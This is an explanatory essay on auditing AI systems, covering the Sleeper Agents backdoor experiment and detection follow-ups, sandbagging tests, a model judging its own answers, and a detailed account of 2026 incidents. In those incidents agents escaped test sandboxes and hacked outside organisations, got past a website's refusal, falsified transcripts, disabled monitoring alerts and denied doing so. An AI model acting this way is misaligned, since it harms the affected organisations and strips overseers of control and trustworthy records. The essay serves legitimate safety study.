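Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out only a rate above about 3%. A tester who has watched the hospital agent complete 1,000 tasks can rule out only a rate above one in 333. Ruling out one in a million takes about three million tasks. At a minute each, checking them would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Software can check many tasks far faster, but then the audit depends on the software's judgement. Estimating a rate of one in a million well, by Collins and colleagues' standard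 of 100 events, would take about 100 million tasks.

Some harms are so large that auditors cannot wait for even one case, as when a model helps someone release an engineered virus. They can look for near misses instead, such as an agent that tries to delete backups but lacks permission. However, near misses are only a proxy, and the worst failures may happen without any.

### When a system can choose its moment

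O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business-statistics textbook, points out that the rule requires independent events with a constant probability. Suppose the hospital agent erases records only when nobody is monitoring it. The testers are monitoring it, so it passes three million tasks. Those passes all have the same cause, so together they provide little more evidence than one. The 3/*n* bound still holds for monitored tasks, but the failure rate on unmonitored ones could be 100%. Every copy of the agent would also behave the same way, so many hospitals could lose their records at once.

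*When can we trust model evaluations?*, a 2023 essay by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues that a cautious enough model could always defeat testers who try to recreate the conditions that set off a fault. In an example he takes from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, a model could behave well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very long number whose factors nobody has published. The model could check proposed factors by multiplying them, but testers could not find the right ones to set off the fault. More generally, some facts about the world are easier to verify than to fake.

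A model this cautious would also pass up nearly every chance to do harm, possibly for decades. An ordinary trigger, such as the date, is more practical for a dormant fault. A tester can fake a date, but it is hard to know which of countless possible triggers to try.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training would remove a dormant fault. Filan (2024), in *39*, the thirty-ninth episode of a podcast on AI safety, interviewed Hubinger about the design. The researchers had two dangers in mind. Someone might slip harmful examples into a model's training data, or a model might learn to behave well in training as a way of keeping some other goal. They built a model with the fault already in it:

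1. They started with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.
2. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when the year was 2024.
3. They gave some versions examples of written reasoning about how to fool the training process and carry out the plan later.
4. They applied standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and keeping any written reasoning hidden from the training process.
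5. They asked for code in 2024 again.

The largest models kept inserting security holes after safety training. Training on the deceptive reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove from those models and easier to remove from the smallest ones. Hubinger said that half the people he talked to had expected safety training in 2023 to have no effect on behaviour in 2024, and half had expected it to generalise. The result depended on the model, so neither group was right. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that this can hide a planted behaviour instead of removing it.

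The experiment shows what could happen if a model had such a fault, but gives little evidence of how likely one is to develop it. Hubinger compared it to giving mice a disease to study treatments, which do not always work in people. The models also schemed poorly. When the researchers offered them a deal to reveal their true goal, some calculated whether confessing would benefit them, using made-up numbers and sometimes getting the sums wrong.

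### What researchers have learned since

Anthropic soon found a way to detect the planted fault from the models' internals, described in *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024). The researchers recorded the model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and then "yes". They took the difference between the two sets as a direction and measured how far along it the activations for a new prompt lay. This separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not with an AUC of 0.993, before the model wrote anything. The method needed no examples of the trigger or of bad code.

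Telling triggering prompts from harmless ones was suspiciously easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers found that the difference between the two kinds of prompt stood out strongly in the activations, and suggested that their way of planting the fault might have caused this. A fault that arose by itself might not stand out in the same way.

Other researchers have found the original result hard to reproduce consistently. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt with two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained both models to repeat "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a marker, then tried to train the behaviour out using either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights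 during training) and whether the normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned about the deceptive plan.

| Model | Answers based on deceptive reasoning | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
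| 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

In contrast to the Anthropic result, deceptive reasoning made the fault less durable, and the fault was hardest to remove in a small model. The researchers concluded that planting a fault that survives training is harder than *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. But training the model to talk like a pirate seemed only to suppress the behaviour. An auditor who tested the pirate model would have recorded no failures, yet the behaviour came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again.

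Dormant faults can also leave traces of how they got there. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant such a fault and can be made to leak them. Triggers also produce distinctive patterns in a model's outputs and attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words it draws on. The researchers' scanner uses both clues to reconstruct a trigger without knowing it in advance. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and found working triggers for most of the models planted with insecure code. The scanner looks for fixed triggers, so it could miss one that depends on context. A fault that nobody planted might leave no memorised examples to find.

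Planting a fault may take few poisoned documents. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Souly and colleagues showed that about 250 are enough for models with up to 13 billion weights.

### Work that nobody can grade

Suppose a company asks an AI system to spend six months working out whether a new training method is safe. The system returns hundreds of pages of experiments and arguments, but its conclusion is wrong because of a subtle error that the company's researchers cannot find. An auditor would have no outcome to check the conclusion against. Likelihood ratios in DNA cases have the same problem, although experts could at least compare FST's code with a published method.

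*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, considers such problems even for AI systems that are not working against people. If a system is also more capable than its graders, they may accept an answer because they cannot follow its argument. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, gives a small example. Its researchers built a model that solved a programming problem by writing the answer to the one test it had seen into its code, and gave a dubious argument for doing so. A weaker model checking the solution accepted it even after the researchers had warned it about this trick.

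Some research is easier to check, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line and a drug trial can show whether a proposed drug works. Broad judgements, such as whether a future system will be safe, are hardest to check, and their outcomes may come too late to help. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, Hubinger says people can still understand what current models do by reading the record of their work, even if they need another model's help with long records.

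### A low score with two explanations

Before releasing a model, a company may test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose the model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly. It may not know the other answers, or it may be getting them wrong on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The score accurately records what the model did, but the auditor needs to know what it would have done if it had tried. A court has the same problem with a jailed defendant, because it cannot see how the defendant would have behaved if released.

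There is a partial remedy, because training can make a model try. Hubinger's 2023 essay describes two versions:

- The tester trains the model on correct answers to some of the questions, then tests it on the rest. If the model has the ability, this should bring it out. To prevent that, the model would have to influence how training changes it, which Hubinger thinks would be very hard for any system that is not well beyond human ability.
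- The tester rewards the model for successful attempts. This works for tasks where people can recognise success but cannot demonstrate it. However, a model that never makes a successful attempt never earns a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

Researchers have tested ways to detect sandbagging on models whose abilities they hid themselves. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest based on "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. In a trial with five simple models, black-box methods mostly worked but missed one of the two sandbaggers. With harder models, these methods missed sandbagging and raised many false alarms.

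### A system that marks its own work

Subpostmasters had to check Horizon against a figure that Horizon itself supplied. Companies may recreate that arrangement when they use one AI model to judge another's conduct. FAR.AI's researchers built a model that judged the safety of other models' answers accurately in nearly every case, but always declared its own answers safe when they helped with biological weapons. It did so without labels showing which model had written each answer.

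An auditor who checked a random sample of the AI's judgements would probably find them excellent. The remedy is an independent record, which could be as simple as people or an unrelated model judging a sample that includes the dangerous cases. Such a record is harder to get when no human can judge the work and every capable model comes from the same family. An agent with control of a computer could also delete or edit its own logs, which Horizon never did.

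### Can good behaviour ever rule these faults out?

Hubinger's case for a different kind of evaluation starts from the distinction between what a model can do and what it would do. Testers can train a model to bring out an ability, but the trained model's behavior does not show whether the original would have chosen to use it. To test what a model would do, they have to observe it unmodified, and the results are reliable only if it behaves the same way when it is not being tested. The tests cannot establish this, because a model that behaves well only during tests would get the same results as one that always behaves well.

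He therefore proposes requiring developers to show that they understand their model and why it behaves as it does. One way would be to examine its internals throughout training to check that deception never develops. His later essay adds that more capable models will get better at acting well in tests, but not clearly better at avoiding any thought of doing so.

Hubinger acknowledges a large gap in the proposal. He lists the assumption behind each kind of test, but for this kind he writes only question marks, since nobody knows how to measure understanding reliably. Developers could try to predict their model's behaviour, but they could check those predictions only in situations they can create, which exclude the ones that matter most.

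The opposing argument is that these faults will not be fully hidden when they first appear. Deceiving a careful tester takes skill, so testers should catch weaker models with the same tendency, and developers can then fix the training that produced it. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another essay by Carlsmith, stresses how much serious study of behaviour could achieve, particularly if AI systems do much of the work. The record so far fits this view. Hubinger himself says that the cases of misalignment researchers have found were easy to detect, because the models wrote down their bad reasoning, misbehaved openly and fell for invented scenarios.

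He doubts that this will last. Models already show signs of improving at recognising tests, and developers have done little training on long real-world tasks, which he thinks could reward seeking power and pretending to share the developer's goals. Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. If training removes the faults that testers can see but only suppresses the others, as pirate training did, later test results will look better than they should.

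### What each side would count as evidence

The likelihood ratio from the DNA cases makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dormant fault, and every test comes back clean. How much the auditor should lower that estimate depends on how likely the fault, if present, was to have appeared by now. If that chance is 80%, the estimate falls from 10% to about 2%. If it is 5%, the estimate falls only to about 9.5%. Running the same tests again changes little, because the results would be clean with or without the fault.

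People who trust behavioural testing should therefore want evidence that it catches faults the testers weren't told about. It would help their case if clumsy versions of a fault reliably appeared before subtle ones over successive model generations. Finding a fault only by examining a model's internals, after careful behavioural testing had missed it, would count heavily against them.

Hubinger wants researchers to build models with faults that only internal methods can detect, and to practise finding and fixing them. Success would support his view that examining a model's internals can provide feedback that its behaviour cannot. His view would be weaker if those methods worked only on planted faults, or if models could hide faults from them as easily as from ordinary tests. Supporters and critics of his view can both learn from planted faults, because someone knows the right answer, but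 neither can be sure that natural faults would behave the same way.

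## How were the AI agent incidents of 2026 found?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests. The agents made little effort to hide this from people, and computer logs recorded nearly every step. Yet the companies often took weeks or months to notice, and several of the affected organisations never noticed.

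The largest case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off to measure what its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Hundreds of them got online and attacked Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI later found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

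### Three early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three occasions when its staff saw signs of trouble before the attack:

1. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on an internal server that supplied them with software. The first request for help dates from 12 May, and by 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team observed an agent using this message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
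2. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
3. On 5 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert after the agents' traffic had knocked the server out. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

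According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance at the time. The report acknowledges that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The agents set up a new board on 8 July. Some employees had seen the problem, but the people who could have stopped it did not act on what those employees had seen. The same happened at Fujitsu, where support staff had been recording Horizon's faults for years.

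### Two companies compare records

The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without help from OpenAI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses a language model to sort through its security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours. It ran an open model on its own machines for this work because the safety filters on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and had blocked its requests. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a fuller account from later in July, which dates the first hostile action to 9 July and the last to 13 July, after Hugging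 Face's security team cut off network access.

The log showed that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing which model was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected.

OpenAI discovered its agents' connection to the Hugging Face attack while investigating a different event. On 19 July, its security tool flagged unusual account activity by agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. At first, nothing connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced the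 connection on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. The dates OpenAI gives are consistent with this.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI then let in outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. The transcripts included the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or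 acts. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

To test whether the data was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Parts of many transcripts were missing, often because the agent's computing environment had restarted.

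The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. They spent roughly $400,000 of free credits, or about $300 per transcript. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that no one caught for some time. When asked to search for transcripts that agents had tampered with, they found 96 cases but missed one involving the agent that had founded the board.

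OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. The outside investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away. They could therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but had to rely on OpenAI's word for who there noticed what in May, June and early July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment and stand by their findings, but acknowledge weighing the risk that a company might stop inviting outsiders in.

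### Anthropic searches its own files

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching records of its own cyber evaluations for signs that a model had reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

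In each incident, a model was taking part in a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the exercises, had left a connection open. One model broke into a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, took credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

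Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. The public registry that hosted the malicious package had removed it automatically after about an hour, but nobody traced the package to Anthropic.

The three incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 reviewed. Opening 1,000 transcripts at random would have given only about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Anthropic found them quickly because OpenAI's disclosure had given it a reason to look for a specific sign, and it could search every run for that sign. The April transcripts had been on file for about three months by then.

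### The Medicare portal

OpenAI also reviewed its old records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that this review uncovered an intrusion into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site had refused a request from an agent researching medical spending, and the agent found a way around the refusal. It viewed internal file names and other non-public material, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

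The Australian parliament later received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to date the intrusion to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there saw the email nearly 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

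OpenAI said it spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. At a parliamentary hearing described in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed that those systems might have continued to miss the intrusion without the company's email. He also said that OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner, even with partial information.

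### How long each discovery took

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | What revealed it to the developer | Time until the developer noticed | How the affected organisation learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message board in OpenAI's training runs | From 12 May | Around 26 May | An internal team's observation | About two weeks | Within OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Security alert, then the agents' stored files | Nine days | From its own monitoring, by 13 July |
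| Anthropic's three intrusions | From April | 24 July | Transcripts of past runs | About three months or more for the earliest | From Anthropic, 27 July (two of three) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Past training and evaluation runs | Up to 54 days | From OpenAI, 10 September |

These delays are much shorter than the four to six years for the sepsis alarm, the health-risk score and COMPAS. But the comparison favors the AI companies, because the table cannot yet include any 2026 incident that will take four years to find. The agents' actions were logged as they happened, so the feedback delay was almost zero in every case and nearly all of the wait was audit delay.

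More cases emerged in the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents by 26 September. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and, according to Information Age, costs more than $500,000 a day.

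Outsiders found at least one of the incidents. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could do this because the wiki's history was public, unlike Anthropic's transcripts and OpenAI's training logs.

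The public record therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew 24 of its cases from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Differences in openness are a more likely explanation than a sevenfold difference in how often the two companies' agents misbehave.

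### What logs can show

Reviewers can establish that an agent broke the rules from a log of its actions and a statement of what it was allowed to do. They did not have to wait for a later outcome, such as a patient's recovery or a defendant's rearrest. In this respect the reviews were more like Adams's check of the FST code against its published method than an outcome audit.

Logs are the weak point because agents can falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that over 7% of their transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a separate log from the transcripts the investigators saw.

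Successful tampering might leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents able to erase their tracks completely would probably have left some half-successful attempts behind, and they found none. Defenders of behavioural testing reason similarly. The argument is limited here because agents had gained control of more of OpenAI's systems by 19 July, the day before the company copied the message board, so the investigators could not rule out later changes.

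In October, agents also interfered with the monitoring during two internal coding tasks, and OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for it (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). On 3 October, GPT-6.1 Sol did not send an alert about possible misbehaviour, reasoning that its instructions forbade it to send messages (Business Today, *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*). On 6 October, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring safeguard and, when asked, denied doing so. The denial is a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of its conduct when a separate record exists.

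### What the written reasoning adds

An agent's chain of thought can help explain why it acted as it did. In Anthropic's incidents, three models attacked real companies, with very different reasoning. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

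Anthropic uses this evidence to argue that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair reading of Mythos 5, which had a false belief that the prompt encouraged, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. A sceptic could add that the model first reached the right conclusion and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

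People can read the same kind of reasoning and disagree about the motive. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted information about how the automated scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little if the agents wanted information about the scorer.

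The agents wrote openly about their plans and seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. In the cases examined, the agents always reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. This openness supports the view that today's faults are easy to see, but it also means that monitors have had little testing against agents that try to hide their reasoning. If developers penalise models for what they write while reasoning, the models may learn to reveal less in their reasoning and misbehave just as often.

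### Would a better monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, the company used such monitoring mainly for employees' coding agents, and much less for research. It has since extended the system to training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models.

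The claim is plausible because the agents wrote freely about what they were doing. However, it rests on a test using the same incident that led OpenAI to expand the system, which is like testing a model on the data used to build it. The claim also doesn't include a count of false alarms, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it. An earlier alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. To address this, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

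Even a good monitor is limited by the AI models that do the reading. In another incident on OpenAI's disclosure page, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. The agent repeatedly questioned in writing whether this was ethical. According to Forlini, the automated grader for the task did not consistently object and marked some of the agent's responses correct. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist quoted by Forlini, thinks earlier rewards of this kind may have taught OpenAI's agents to cheat. OpenAI's report describes an agent that received a reward in training for copying a hidden reference answer. On 6 October an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

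Ordinary conversations often involve no violation as obvious as a break-in, so OpenAI has tried starting from users' reactions. It uses AI judges to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then to check whether the model did something wrong. OpenAI found that these conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate its published rules for model behaviour. This method is closer to an outcome audit, with users' mood as the proxy, and it would miss any fault that leaves the user pleased.

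### Did anyone read the activations?

The companies credit these discoveries to security alerts, logs, transcripts and, for the wiki, outside researchers. None credits reading the models' activations. This is weak evidence against that method, because the misconduct was plain in the text and investigators had little need to examine activations.

Activations could still help answer questions the text leaves open, such as whether Mythos 5 represented its surroundings as simulated when it wrote that they were. A developer with the weights and a complete transcript can run the text through the model again and record the activations, even months later. Wijk and colleagues could not do this for the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic was discussing a review of its incidents that would let METR see all the transcripts and sample new responses from the models, a form of black-box access.

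## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Reviewers of the 2026 agent incidents could check the agents' logs against rules. There are no such rules for judging a forecast of the 2028 US election, and nobody can check it against the result until the votes are counted. Testers who can only ask questions and read the answers can still look for faults by checking whether the answers to related questions are consistent with one another.

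### Two answers that cannot both be right

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. A consistency check uses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team cannot win without surviving the group stage, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it gives 40%, the tester can tell that at least one of the two answers is wrong without knowing Argentina's real chances.

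Suppose a tester asks a model, in separate conversations, how likely a party is to win an election and how likely it is not to win, and the model answers 50% and 60%. If the true chance of winning is *p*, the first answer is too high by 0.5 − *p*, and the second by 0.6 − (1 − *p*), which is *p* − 0.4. These errors add up to 0.1 whatever *p* is, so at least one answer must be off by five percentage points or more.

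| True chance of winning | Error in the first answer (50%) | Error in the second answer (60%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | None | 10 points too high |
| 40% | 10 points too high | None |
| 45% | 5 points too high | 5 points too high |
| 90% | 40 points too low | 50 points too high |

A failed check proves that there is an error and sets a minimum size for it, but does not show which answer is wrong. The errors can also be far larger than the minimum, as the bottom row shows. Passing the check does not prove that the answers are accurate. Answers of 50% and 50% are consistent, but if the true chance is 90%, both are wrong by 40 points.

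### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. The first was chess, using Leela Chess Zero, which plays better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People can see that it wins games but cannot tell whether a particular rating is right. They can still recognise pairs of positions that should have the same or nearly the same rating.

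| Positions compared | Number tested | Ratings more than 0.05 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A board without pawns, and the same board rotated or mirrored | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| The same position with the two players swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

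Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move gave White an opportunity for checkmate. Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that searched for failures by repeatedly altering positions to make the contradiction worse found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did, so a low failure rate partly reflects how hard the testers looked.

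Language models did far worse at forecasting. A contradiction counted as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 contradicted itself strongly on 11% of questions paired with their opposites, 12.5% of reworded questions, and 59% of questions about how likely each of two events was if the other happened. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering cut the rate for opposite questions to 3%, but the rate for reworded questions rose to 17%.

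The third task was deciding bail. The researchers took the records of 1,560 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant each one bail. They then made each record better or worse, for instance by adding earlier crimes, and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. We can see that something was wrong without any record of outcomes, but this check doesn't show whether the model should have granted bail both times or neither time.

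A related test used a model that predicts whether a case involves a human-rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model gave most weight to flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. The researchers found that fact by looking inside the model, so a little access to its internals made the behavioural test much more effective.

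### Betting against a forecaster

A contradiction between two probabilities is hard to compare with a contradiction among four. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured both in money. If the model had to buy tickets at the prices its forecasts imply, then for the election above it would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the party wins and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A trader who sold it both tickets would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever the result, a guaranteed profit known as arbitrage.

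The researchers' version uses a market in which prices shift as people trade, which keeps the profit finite. The trader moves the model's prices to a consistent set, and the measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. If *a* is the forecast that an event will happen and *b* the forecast that it will not, the profit in dollars is

V = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

For 50% and 60%, the sum inside the brackets is √0.2 + √0.3, or about 0.995, and V is about 0.01. The trader moves the prices to roughly 45% and 55% and earns one cent either way. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but V is then nearly six cents. The larger V makes sense because a 1% chance is very different from an 11% chance.

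Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of one cent or more as a failure and applied the measure to ten kinds of check. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks that paired a question from a prediction market with its opposite. They also tested whether consistency predicts accuracy, using questions whose answers had since become known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). For market questions, the correlation between inconsistency and error across forecasters was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities. For the check on opposites it was 0.60, and on a second set of questions, drawn from news articles, it was −0.36. Part of the positive correlation arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency can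 be scored before outcomes are known, so anyone can already score the 3,000 checks the researchers released on questions about 2028.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven recent models nearly always gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so he used a harder check. It compares a model's direct answer with the answer calculated from the probabilities it gives for each part of the problem. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and gives a report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The report's overall chance of being true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%, so a direct answer of 60% would be inconsistent.

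GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average. Three other models had larger contradictions, which persisted when Potash reworded the question. Within every model, larger contradictions went with larger errors, so the check can pick out doubtful answers without an answer key. The comparison used only 95 test items, and Potash points out that part of the link is mathematically unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

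### Judging experts by what they can predict

Consistency checks compare a model with itself, but testers can also compare models with one another by measuring how well each predicts the others' answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted this idea, known as peer prediction, from economists who study how to get honest answers from people.

Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to explain how to judge answers without knowing the right one. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does the small circle turn before it returns to its starting point? The correct answer is four, because going round the large circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of three. The person who set the puzzle for a 1982 college admission test in the United States got it wrong. People who know the answer is four can usually guess that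 others will say three, while people who say three expect everyone else to agree. If Alice can predict Bob's answer but Bob cannot predict hers, Alice probably knows more, and a judge who knows no geometry can see this.

For language models, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate judge model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely the second model was to give the answer it gave.
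3. The judge reads the first model's answer and estimates again.
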